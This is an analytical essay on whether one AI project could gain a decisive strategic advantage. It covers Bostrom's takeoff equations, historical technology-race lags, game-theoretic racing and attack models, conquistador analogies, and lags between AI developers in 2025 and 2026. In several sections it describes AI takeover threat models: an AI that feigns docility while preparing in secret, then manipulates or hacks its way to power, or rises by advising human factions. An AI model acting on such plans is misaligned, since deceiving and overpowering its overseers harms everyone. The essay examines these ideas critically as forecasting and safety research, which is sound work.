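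Bostrom saw that the main drawback of a singleton was that a bad one would face no outside pressure like the kind that states face. A badly run state can be overtaken or invaded, its people can emigrate, and they can see that others live better. With good enough surveillance and mind control, a bad singleton might last forever.

Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form. He pointed to the long trend from bands of hunter-gatherers through chiefdoms and city-states to nations and international organisations. The trend is weak evidence, since it could just as well stop at a handful of rival blocs. In one respect it has reversed, because the United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now. His argument about technology, which became the core of his book, doesn't depend on the trend.

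### From a lead to a definition

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead that makes world domination possible; before that, he had only described the lead. He then asked whether one project would gain such an advantage, whether that project would use it to suppress competitors and form a singleton, and how large the winning project would be. He measured size by how many people's wishes would control the machine's design, not by how many people would work on it.

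The singleton is still an abstract notion in the book. Bostrom wrote in an endnote that a singleton might be "more akin to an extra law of nature than to a yelling despot", which is close to what Yudkowsky had wanted from a Sysop. A decisive advantage therefore gives one project the power to decide, but does not necessarily lead to tyranny.

### Effort divided by difficulty

Good's argument had left out how quickly better machines would get harder to design. Bostrom set that difficulty against the effort that goes into the design:

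rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort going into a system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. Bostrom acknowledged that the equation is only qualitative until someone specifies how to measure these quantities, but it shows that a takeoff could be fast either because effort grows quickly or because improvement is easy.

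Recalcitrance often rises as people use up the easy improvements, but Bostrom thought it might be low around the human level. If human-level software arrived late, there might already be enough computers to run vast numbers of copies, which he called a hardware overhang. There might also be a content overhang, since a system that had just learned to read well could take in the whole internet. Or one missing insight might hold the field back for so long that, once somebody had it, the AI would jump from below the human level to far above it.

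Language models have fitted this only partly. They took in much of the internet while still well below human level in most respects, so they used up a good deal of the content overhang before reaching that level. Bostrom also allowed that the first human-level machine might come from a large project with expensive supercomputers, which nobody could cheaply scale up a thousandfold. That is closer to how the leading companies work now. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff looked more likely but that he could not rule out a slow one.

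The effort comes from the system itself, the project building it, and the rest of the world. At first the system contributes little. Later it may reach what Bostrom called the crossover, where it contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else combined. From then on, any gain in its ability also increases the effort going into the next improvement.

Bostrom worked through two cases. In one, recalcitrance is a constant k, and the system applies all its intelligence I to improving itself. Then dI/dt = I/k, so intelligence grows exponentially as I = Ae^(t/k). A follower on the same curve stays behind by the same factor for as long as this continues, as Birch did when Alder's doubling time was fixed.

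In the other case, people outside the system supply a constant effort c, and its ability doubles every 18 months. Constant effort can only produce steady doublings if recalcitrance falls as ability rises, so Bostrom set it at 1/I, which gives dI/dt = cI. At the crossover the system's own effort I has grown to equal c, so the total effort has doubled, and the equation becomes:

dI/dt = (c + I) × I

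The next doubling takes 7.5 months instead of 18, and the system is a thousand times as capable within 17.9 months. Mathematically, its ability becomes infinite at 18 months, though Bostrom noted that physical limits would take effect before then.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that outside effort stayed constant while ability doubled. In an endnote, Bostrom conceded that spending on chip factories and the number of people in the industry had grown, so Moore's law (the steady improvement in computing power per dollar) did not by itself show such fast progress for a fixed amount of effort. He thought an 18-month doubling was more plausible once software advances were included. If effort had instead grown in step with ability, the same record of doublings would imply constant recalcitrance, and the system would grow exponentially after the crossover instead of reaching infinity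 in a finite time.

### What a six-month lead turns into

Bostrom did not work out what his second case means for a project that is six months behind, so the figures in the table are calculated from his equation. The calculation assumes that the follower moves along the same curve with the same outside effort, that nothing leaks from the leader, that the leader does not interfere, and that recalcitrance keeps falling throughout. The solution is I/(c + I) = 2^(t/18 − 1), where t is the number of months since a project's crossover and ability at the crossover is set to 1.

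| Months since the leader's crossover | Leader's ability | Follower's ability | Leader's ability divided by follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 7.5 | 2 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 15.5 | 10 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 17.7 | 100 | 3.7 | 27 |
| just under 18 | 1,000 | 3.8 | 260 |

For more than 15 months after its crossover, the leader is less than four times as capable as the follower. Over the next two and a half months, it becomes about 260 times as capable, although neither project has changed its methods and the lag is still six months. Someone comparing the two projects a year after the leader's crossover would see a modest commercial lead.

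The gap is also temporary. The follower reaches a thousandfold six months after the leader does. If physical limits stop the leader at about that level, its lead becomes decisive in this model only if it can do something within roughly six months that the follower cannot undo.

Grace noted that before the crossover, most of the improvement in the leading system comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. This fits the top row of the table.

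Bostrom gave an example in which a project takes one year to get from the human level to strong superintelligence, by which he meant intelligence vastly greater than that of all humanity combined. The leader starts six months before its nearest competitor. It needs nine months to reach the crossover and three more to finish, so it finishes three months before the follower reaches the crossover, even though the two takeoffs overlap for six months. Bostrom compared the projects to two cyclists on a hill, where the gap widens when the one in front gets over the top and starts down the other side.

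The example works because the six-month lead is longer than the three-month sprint after the crossover. If the crossover came six months into the same one-year takeoff, the follower would reach it just as the leader finished. If it came three months in, the follower would be three months into its own sprint by then.

Bostrom argued that the speed of takeoff affects how many projects go through it at once. He thought that two projects would be very unlikely to overlap in a fast takeoff, that several probably would in a slow one, and that a takeoff lasting months or years could go either way. He based his estimate of the likely lag between projects, a few months to a few years, on twentieth-century races such as the one for the atomic bomb. He did not expect lags to disappear, because some projects will always have better staff or stumble on better ideas.

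### Whether followers can keep up

Hanson's strongest point had been that information leaks. Bostrom accepted that imitation holds a leader back, but he doubted that it does so more strongly the further ahead the leader gets. A follower may fall so far behind that it can't understand or use what the leader is doing, much as a cyclist who drops too far back loses the shelter of the rider in front. This might happen because the leader has moved to a kind of technology that the follower doesn't have. A leader far enough ahead could also protect its secrets better, or sabotage its competitors.

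A reader called Larks in Grace's reading group did not see why a rival that could look at the leader's code could not just run it. Another commenter replied that the rival might take a while to accept that its own approach was worse, and that the code might suit only the leader's computers. These reasons justify a delay of weeks or months, which could be enough in Bostrom's one-year example. But a follower with the code and similar computers is no longer far behind. Bostrom's argument is much stronger for ideas that followers have to learn than for files they can copy.

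He also thought an AI would leak fewer secrets than a human organisation. Companies and armies become less efficient as they grow, partly because their members have interests of their own. Some sell secrets or leave to work for a competitor. The parts of an AI need not have preferences that differ from those of the whole, so it could grow without these problems and pursue a secret plan for a long time.

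This advantage arrives late, because people run the project until the AI can do most of the work, and Bostrom agreed that the usual problems would limit the project until then. He also admitted in an endnote that an early AI might be especially easy to steal, since it is software and would fit on a portable memory device. The loyalty of the parts depends on the system being one agent rather than many copies that serve different owners.

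### Builders, owners and governments

The leader's own government could also intervene. A fast takeoff would leave it no time to react, but it could act beforehand if it thought a project was close. Bostrom also expected powerful states to try to acquire foreign projects by espionage, bribery, kidnapping or conquest, and perhaps to destroy those they could not acquire. Christiano similarly thought an economically dominant firm was more likely to have its assets seized by force than to start seizing other people's.

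All this requires governments to notice in time. Bostrom saw little sign in 2014 that intelligence agencies were looking for promising AI projects, and he listed reasons why they might continue to miss them. A secret project could pose as ordinary software development. Respected scientists might avoid the subject because cranks had taken it up, and industry might lobby against anything that cast doubt on a profitable business. Even the atomic bomb project took persuasion. The physicist Leo Szilard convinced Eugene Wigner, who convinced Albert Einstein to sign a letter to President Roosevelt.

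Bostrom thought AI research would be difficult to monitor because it needed only a personal computer. Governments have now noticed AI, and the leading projects are hard to hide because of their large computing budgets.

The people who build an AI need not be the ones who control it. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, most of them construction workers and building operators, but the American government controlled it and was ultimately accountable to an electorate of about a tenth of the world's adults. A small team could likewise build an AI that a whole country controls. Several countries could share one project, though Bostrom thought they would first need to trust one another a great deal. He illustrated the difficulty with the 1986 Reykjavik summit, where Ronald Reagan offered to share missile defence technology with the Soviet Union. Mikhail Gorbachev did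 not believe him, because the Americans would not even share their milking technology.

### Six superpowers

An AI that is more intelligent than people still has to turn that advantage into power over them. Bostrom listed six abilities that would help it do so: improving its own intelligence, strategic planning, manipulating people, hacking, inventing technology and doing economically valuable work. He called each a superpower if a system excelled at it. A system that excelled only at improving its own intelligence could use that ability to acquire the others, so he did not think it mattered much if an early AI was good at programming and very bad at dealing with people.

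Bostrom's takeover story has four phases. First, people build an AI that can improve itself. It then passes the crossover and becomes superintelligent. Next, it prepares in secret, perhaps while pretending to be docile. Finally, it acts openly once nobody can stop it. Bostrom added that the AI would avoid any plan that people today could already see was certain to fail.

The condition is reasonable, but it makes the power step hard to argue against. Whenever a critic finds a flaw in one plan, a defender can reply that the machine would have noticed it and chosen another. This reply shows that the machine would pick the best plan available, but not that any available plan would work. Bostrom came closest to conceding this in an endnote, where he wrote that superintelligence would be less of an advantage in biotechnology or nanotechnology to the extent that design and modelling cannot replace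 physical experiments.

Christiano described another way for a small group to become powerful. If AI research suddenly went from a minor part of the economy to most of what mattered, a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources might end up with 90 percent. This would require the change to surprise everyone else, since otherwise they would already have invested in AI research too. He thought this was not too likely.

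### Why a winner might hold back

A project that could take over the world might still hold back, as the United States did during its nuclear monopoly. Bostrom gave several reasons why human groups hold back, then asked whether each would apply to an AI.

People get less from each extra unit of wealth or land than from the last. Few would bet everything they own on a fifty-fifty chance of doubling it, and no sensible state would risk all its territory for a one-in-ten chance of ten times as much. Both bets are fair, meaning the average outcome equals the stake. An AI that valued each additional unit of resources as much as the last would be indifferent to these bets and would take any bet that was slightly better than fair.

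People also follow rules that don't aim to maximize anything. They refuse to do certain things whatever the benefit, settle for what is good enough, and act as their position seems to require. They are also unsure what their actions would lead to. Revolutions often fail to produce what their leaders promised, which discourages people from trying anything unprecedented and irreversible. An AI might have no such scruples and might foresee the consequences more clearly.

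Members of a group also have to worry about one another. Suppose 60 people out of a group of 100 seize power and shut out the other 40. Nothing then prevents 35 of the 60 from shutting out the other 25, or 20 of those 35 from shutting out the remaining 15. Each of the original 100 therefore has a reason to defend the existing rules. A single unified agent would not have this problem. Bostrom noted that a group in control of an AI might still have it, unless its members found some new way to commit themselves to an agreement.

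Finally, taking over the world is expensive. Bostrom thought that even in the late 1940s the cost of conquest by nuclear war would have been almost unthinkably large. A big enough technological lead would reduce the cost, and he imagined a leader so advanced that, by advertising the benefits of global unity, it could persuade most people in other countries to disarm. If the aim was a fair and effective world government, he was not sure there would be a good moral objection.

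These comparisons show only that an AI could lack each of the restraints. Whether it would depends on what its builders put into it, and a machine can have diminishing returns or firm rules as easily as a person can. Bostrom said only that an AI need not share human preferences. The claim that a stronger advantage takes less sacrifice to use is better supported, since it applies to any holder, human or not.

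### When attacking is a gamble

Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, had already considered a machine that might defeat humanity but could not be sure of winning. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had argued that almost any goal would give a capable AI reasons to protect itself and acquire resources. Shulman replied that these drives are less threatening in a less powerful machine. An AI that is less likely to win also has less reason to fight, because it has more to lose by giving up the benefits of cooperation.

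Suppose an AI values a successful attack at W, a failed one at F and cooperation at C, and its chance of success is p. It does better by attacking if pW + (1 − p)F is greater than C, that is, if p is greater than (C − F)/(W − F). If success is worth 100 and failure 0, an AI that gets 5 from cooperating should attack if its chance of success is above 5 percent, while an AI that gets 90 should attack only if its chance is above 90 percent.

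So Shulman suggested raising C if nobody can make AI reliably safe. One way is to build systems whose demands for resources people can easily meet. Another is to commit credibly to narrowing the difference between what a potentially threatening AI would get by cooperating and what it would get by winning. The second is harder because the AI has to believe that people will keep their word and will still be able to.

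A decisive advantage is the extreme case in which p, the AI's chance of winning, is close to 1. People can no longer deter the AI by making failure worse, and it will cooperate only if cooperation gives it nearly everything that winning would. An AI that is easy to satisfy might still be peaceful, unlike one that wants as much as possible. Shulman's analysis therefore matters most in a period when AI is dangerous but not yet dominant. That period would be short in a fast takeoff and could last for years in a slow one.

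### The premise as a rule of the game

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman asked how the prospect of a decisive first AI would affect the people trying to build it. They assumed, rather than argued, that the first AI would be that powerful, citing Good and the philosopher David Chalmers for the claim.

In their model, n teams compete. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the teams don't care who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

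In the model's equilibrium, no team could do better by changing only its own choice. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all n teams choose the same safety level s and each has a 1/n chance of winning. Suppose one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning goes up by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, so each team chooses s = μ/(en), or complete safety (s = 1) if that is more than 1.

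If every team knows every other team's capability, the most capable team always wins, but it has to cut its precautions just enough that the runner-up won't try to overtake it. The leading team's safety level is its lead in capability divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, so two evenly matched teams take almost no precautions. In an intermediate case, each team knows only its own capability, and the weakest teams take the biggest risks.

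Putting numbers into the formulas gives these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams, enmity and μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

More teams generally make disaster more likely, and so does more enmity. A higher μ makes it less likely, because skill then matters more and teams gain less by skimping on safety. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information is harmful. Teams are safest when none of them knows any team's capability, including its own. Whether it is worse for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on how hostile they are. The effect of adding teams reverses when each team knows only its own capability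 and skill matters a lot. More teams then reduce the risk, because a weak and desperate team is less likely to win.

They recommended that teams build trust, share discoveries or merge. They also saw a conflict in their advice, because keeping capabilities secret can reduce the risk in some situations but makes it harder to build the trust that agreements need.

The rules of the game assume that the first AI is decisive. The contest ends when that AI exists, nobody else's precautions matter after that, and every team loses everything in a disaster. The results therefore can't count as evidence that the first AI would be decisive. They do show why the belief matters, since teams that expect the winner to take everything have the same reason to take fewer precautions whether or not they are right.

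The probabilities change if the premise is wrong. A team that expected to come second with a working AI of its own would lose less by being careful. But if any sufficiently careless team could cause a global disaster, wherever it finished, then preventing one would depend on every team's precautions, not just the winner's.

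## How far leaders have been ahead in past technology races

Bostrom's view that a fast takeoff would have one winner depended on an estimate of the usual lag between the leader and its nearest rival in reaching a capability. He based the estimate on six contests between the United States and the Soviet Union and gave the lags, very approximately, in months. The last column of the table shows how his figures change with a different but equally reasonable milestone.

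| Race | Leader | Bostrom's lag (months) | Lag by another milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States | 49 | same |
| Fusion bomb | United States | 36 | 9 (first Soviet test with any fusion) |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union | 4 | same |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union | 1 | 10 (first American in orbit) |
| Intercontinental missile | United States | 4 | Soviet Union ahead by 15 (first full-range flight) |
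| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States | 60 | same |

Three of Bostrom's six lags were between one and four months, and the other three were between three and five years, so none was near the median of 20 months. The three races with short lags were almost a single race, because the Soviet Union used versions of the same rocket, the R-7, for its first satellite, its first manned flight and its first intercontinental missile. The six cases therefore provide less independent evidence than they seem to.

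All six lags are longer than a fast takeoff and much shorter than one lasting decades, so Bostrom could draw firm conclusions only for those two extremes. If a takeoff lasts about a year, whether two projects overlap depends on whether AI resembles the races with short lags or those with long ones. A rival four months behind would be well into its own takeoff when the leader finished, while a rival three years behind would not have started. Bostrom's worked example gave the leader a six-month lead, but none of the races he listed had a lag of that length.

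He added in an endnote that the lag also depends on how many serious projects there are. If their completion times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one year, the average gap between the first two is about 13.5 months with two projects, eight months with five and still more than four months with a hundred.

Lags used to be far longer. China kept silk-making to itself for more than two thousand years, punishing anyone who revealed the technique with death, and Europeans learned to make porcelain about eleven centuries after the Chinese. Bostrom thought mathematical inventions might be more like AI, because they need no new factories. His example was public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key. Academics published the two main methods in 1976 and 1978, but British government cryptographers had known them since the early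 1970s. They kept this lead secret for decades and made little use of it.

Bostrom's choice of races limits what they can show about AI. He picked contests that both superpowers considered important, so the follower was always trying hard to catch up, often with the help of spies. He left out the race to put a person on the Moon, which has no lag to measure because the Soviet Union gave up. Most of his dates also mark a first demonstration, which can come years before anyone has a useful number of the devices, and this matters most for the atomic bomb.

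### Four years with the only bomb

In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), the philosopher Toby Ord compares the wartime atomic projects of five major powers. He describes how the basic ideas spread almost immediately. After news of nuclear fission came out in January 1939, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each realised within about a week that a chain reaction might be possible. A badly run committee then oversaw the American project for three years, and British scientists had to explain to the Americans that a uranium bomb would work only with fast neutrons.

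The United States pulled ahead when its government committed to building the bomb. The government spent more than a hundred times as much on the project in the next three years as in the previous three, and at its peak the project employed a thousandth of the population. The Soviet project had about 20 scientists in 1943. The 49-month lag therefore largely reflects how late the Soviet government made the bomb a priority and how long it took to build the industry. Soviet spies had obtained the design of the American plutonium bomb by 1945, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy, but the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and find uranium. Someone who steals an AI model needs computers to run it, but may be able to get those much faster.

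The Americans and British also tried to control the supply of uranium. Ord writes that by the end of the war they held about 90 percent of the world's high-grade ore. The shortage seriously constrained the Soviet Union, but low-grade ore is too common for anyone to control in the long run. The head of the Soviet project thought that uranium found in defeated Germany had brought the project's first reactor forward by about a year.

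The United States had few bombs at first, even though it had a monopoly on them. The American figures in the following table are official, and the Soviet ones are historians' estimates.

| End of year | American warheads | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 5 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 200 |

These early bombs were difficult to use. A team of about 40 specialists needed two days to assemble one, and in 1948 only about 30 bombers, all in one unit in New Mexico, could carry them. The bombers also needed bases in Britain or elsewhere overseas to reach the main Soviet cities. In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated what a planned attack on 70 Soviet cities would achieve. It expected 2.7 million deaths and the loss of 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industrial capacity. It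 did not expect the Soviet Union to surrender, and thought the Soviet army could still advance into western Europe and the Middle East.

One commenter in Katja Grace's reading group thought the United States could have dominated the world by attacking in the first year and replacing its bombs quickly while the Soviet Union was off balance. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing a huge territory, much of its army and most of its factories to Germany in 1941 and 1942. The stockpile figures support the second commenter, at least for 1946, when the United States could not have replaced its bombs quickly.

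Some prominent people wanted to use the American nuclear monopoly before it ended. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in 1946 that a realistic United States would destroy the atomic programme of any country it did not fully trust. John von Neumann reportedly asked why the country should bomb the Russians tomorrow and not today, though Bostrom suggests he may have been trying to impress anti-communists in the defence establishment. The philosopher Bertrand Russell seems for a few years to have favoured threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of atomic energy. President Truman rejected preventive war, and in 1950 the Air Force suspended the head of its war college, Major General Orvil Anderson, after he told a newspaper that he could destroy the Soviet bomb sites in a week if ordered to.

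The Baruch Plan, which the United States put to the United Nations in June 1946, proposed a peaceful use for the American nuclear monopoly. An international agency would take over uranium and thorium mining and nuclear technology, and the great powers would give up their Security Council vetoes on nuclear matters, so that none could block its own punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Stalin could also see that the United States and its allies would easily outvote him, and he rejected the plan.

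The American atomic monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in June 1948. The United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, but these were not among the few that could carry atomic bombs. The blockade lasted almost eleven months, and the western powers got through it by flying in food and coal.

These facts support the view that the American nuclear lead was never decisive. Until at least 1948, the United States could have done terrible damage to the Soviet Union but could not have conquered it, let alone the world. However, Bostrom suggested that the United States might have reached a decisive position if it had built bombs as fast as it could and then threatened to destroy any new nuclear programme. The stockpile grew thirteenfold in the last two years of the monopoly, so a determined effort from 1945 might have produced a much larger force before the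 monopoly ended.

To carry out this plan, the United States would have had to decide on it years before it had the means, and to know where the Soviet plants were and how long it had left. In July 1949 the CIA thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was the middle of 1953, but the Soviet Union tested one eight weeks later.

The American nuclear monopoly was not decisive as it stood, and it might have become decisive only if the government had intended from the start to use it that way. In Bostrom's account, a project first gains the advantage and then chooses what to do with it, but those two steps are harder to separate here. The American lead in deliverable nuclear weapons was probably greatest in the mid-1950s, well after the monopoly had ended, but by then a war would have exposed America's allies to Soviet bombs.

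### Small forces and large empires

Christiano thought a small project would need an enormous jump in productivity to outcompete the world. In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, who studied AI forecasting, argued against this kind of reasoning in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. His examples were three conquests from the early sixteenth century:

- Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and 13 horses. Two years later he took the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán, a city of more than 200,000 people.
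- Francisco Pizarro arrived in the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, captured the emperor at a meeting and ruled through him and a series of puppets.
- Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, seized ports around the Indian Ocean from states that were far richer and sometimes had more cannon.

Kokotajlo argued that the invaders' weapons were better but not overwhelmingly so, and that they won largely through strategy and diplomacy, which they had practised in earlier conquests. They knew little about the places they invaded, and they fought one another. He inferred that an AI without vastly superior technology might advise one human faction against the others and end up in charge.

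In the comments, Matthew Barnett replied that disease was the main cause in the Americas. Smallpox had killed the Inca emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, and the fight over the succession had become a civil war. Kokotajlo answered that even if disease had cut an empire's strength by 90 percent, a force that seemed to have beaten an enemy 10,000 times its size would still have beaten one 1,000 times its size, which he found astonishing. Barnett thought a society that loses so many people, including its leaders, falls apart and loses far more than 90 percent of its ability to resist. Kokotajlo replied that the toll at the time was probably closer to half, and that Cortés had already seized the Aztec emperor and won important allies before smallpox struck.

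Kokotajlo at first added a caveat that such conquests need times of chaos, but he withdrew it after reading three long histories of the subject. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that his overall opinion had not changed.

The size of the Spanish force is misleading, though, because most of the attackers were local. By Kokotajlo's own figures, Cortés attacked Tenochtitlán with about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local warriors. A 2021 Oxford University Press blog article calls the small heroic band a myth that grew out of European accounts, and describes the role of the people of Tlaxcala, who had their own reasons for fighting the Aztecs. *Making Historical Arguments*, a Macmillan textbook exercise, adds that hundreds of thousands of others helped Cortés by not coming to the Aztecs' defence.

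Kokotajlo can accept all this, because he expects an AI to recruit human allies too. But Cortés's force, though useful, could not have beaten everyone who might resist. He relied on divisions in the empire and on allies who did not foresee that Spain would later break its treaties with them. An AI or a company would need similar divisions, and similarly trusting allies, across the whole world.

Albuquerque's conquests are supposed to show that the pattern holds without an epidemic. The political scientist J. C. Sharman, in *Empires of the Weak*, argues that Europeans had no general military superiority in this period. They controlled the sea largely because the major Asian powers were land empires that cared little about it, and they often had to defer to those empires on land. Albuquerque's success is therefore weak evidence that a small force can overpower a strong opponent that is determined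 to resist.

The conquistadors also had some notable failures, although Kokotajlo said there were not many to set against their successes. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in 1520, landed in Florida in 1528 and marched inland with about 300 men, of whom four survived. Albuquerque failed to take Aden in 1513, and a Chinese fleet drove the Portuguese away from the coast near Guangzhou in 1521. The successes show that counting soldiers or wealth is a poor way to predict who will win, but they are much less informative about how often a small force with a modest advantage succeeds.

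### A jump in performance, and what people do with it

The conquests raise the question of how often anyone gets a sudden, large advantage. AI Impacts, which published Kokotajlo's essay, searched the history of technology for sudden jumps. By 2020 it had found ten that were each equal to more than a century of progress at the earlier rate on some measure. The most striking was in the energy nuclear weapons released per kilogram, which jumped by the equivalent of thousands of years of progress. But AI Impacts did not find clear evidence that the first nuclear weapons delivered more explosive power per dollar, which helps explain why the United States had so few of them in 1947.

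Few of the other jumps gave anyone much power. They include an Egyptian pyramid, a bridge, and the first telegraph cable across the Atlantic, which failed after about three weeks. A technology can jump suddenly on one measure without giving its makers a lead over everyone else.

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argued that being first matters less than most people think for general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which improve over a long time and have uses throughout the economy. On his account, a country gains from these technologies by spreading them widely, which depends on having many ordinary engineers and good links between universities and industry. In the late nineteenth century Germany dominated the new chemical industry, but the United States became the leading economy, partly because it was better at spreading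 machine tools and mechanical engineering across many industries, a process that took decades.

If AI is like this, a few months' lead in the best model is worth little to a state whose firms and armed forces cannot use it well. Bostrom gives the example of the wheel, which people in the Americas had invented before Columbus but used only for toys, probably because they had no good draught animals. But Ding's evidence is about economic power, and a state can sometimes get what it needs from a few weapons without changing the rest of its economy. His cases also involve technologies that people had to learn to install and operate. AI agents may eventually do some of that work themselves, which would shorten the delay between invention and use.

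### Lags between AI developers in 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI, a research group, now measures lags in AI directly by combining many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that every model at the top of the index since 2023 had come from the United States, and that Chinese models were an average of seven months behind, with a range of four to 14 months. That average is close to the six months Bostrom used in his example. It falls between his two groups of races, since none of the six had a lag between four months and three years.

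The gap between open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, and models that companies keep to themselves is a rough guide to how fast abilities spread to everyone. Edwards and Emberson (2026) report in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* that the gap averaged four months from January 2026, slightly more than the three months Epoch AI had reported the previous October. The average gap in score was eight points. At the 14 points a year that Epoch AI has measured for the frontier, eight points would be nearly seven months of progress, which does not quite agree with its four-month figure.

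In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 explains one reason for such differences. Companies release models every few weeks or months, so the follower's score usually falls between the scores of two earlier leading models. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, and Epoch AI scored it at 151.6. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 that November. Moonshot's lag was therefore eight months if measured from GPT-5, which it had passed, or five months if measured from Gemini 3 Pro, which it had not. The margin of error on Kimi K2.6's score was about 11 points wide, equivalent to more than nine months of progress.

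Other measurements give similar results. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, put the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) reported a performance gap of 2.7 percent, citing Stanford University's annual AI Index. The two figures are compatible, because a small difference in test scores can take months to close, especially when the leading models are already near the top of the scale.

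In November 2026, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months because of American export controls on chips and a crackdown on copying American models through their answers. Gul (2026) notes in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that China has dozens of strong developers, while the United States has three leaders. With that many followers, at least one is likely to be fairly close at any time, even if one company runs into trouble.

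The leading American companies are much closer to one another. On October 28, 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the Intelligence Index, run by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, while it was open only to selected users. Three weeks later, Google released its next model, Gemini 4 Neon, which Artificial Analysis ranked third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. A company can't do much with a lead of a few weeks before a rival catches up, unless AI is improving far faster than it is now.

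Rankings like these mostly compare models that outsiders can test. A company could have a much longer lead with a model it keeps for internal use, and nobody outside would know. The lead could also be smaller than it appears, since the company in second place may have a better model it hasn't released.

### A seven-month lead at breaking into computers

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is the clearest recent case of a developer getting ahead in an ability with direct military uses. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI combined about 15 tests, most of which measure how well a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, was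 about three months ahead of the trend, so Anthropic's lead over its nearest known rival was closer to four months than seven.

An attacker also has to find the flaws, and the advance there is less clear. Recorded serious flaws at 21 major organisations were 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May, but spending on looking for flaws had also jumped. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data, and reported four others that were false alarms. A researcher with early access said in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) that AI had been finding more bugs than people could handle "for months if not years".

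Anthropic used its lead for defence. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations Mythos Preview so they could find and repair flaws in their own software, and offered up to $100 million in free use. In June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Epoch AI thought that wide access to these abilities without such safeguards would probably force everyone to repair software much faster to avoid a large rise in successful attacks.

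Even an unrestricted Mythos Preview would have fallen far short of a decisive strategic advantage, since breaking into computers does not by itself defeat armies or hold territory. But a less cautious owner could have used its lead for theft or sabotage, and others were likely to catch up. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, argued that the abilities would not stay exclusive to Anthropic or the United States, and noted that the British government thought AI's hacking abilities were doubling every four months. In July, the British and American testing institutes found Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, significantly below the newest frontier models at hacking tasks (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The organisations in Project Glasswing therefore had at least three months to make repairs before a Chinese open-weight model came close.

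## Whether a lead still decides when progress is gradual, 2014 to 2021

Recent lags between AI developers range from a few weeks to about nine months. Whether a lead that short could be decisive depends on how much a project must improve before it can take on the rest of the world. In Grace's reading group in 2014, Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to do so.

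World output was about $80 trillion that year. A billion dollars made 10,000 times as effective would be equivalent to $10 trillion, an eighth of that output, which Christiano called a modest fraction. Made 1,000 times as effective, it would be equivalent to $1 trillion, compared with world military spending of about $1.8 trillion.

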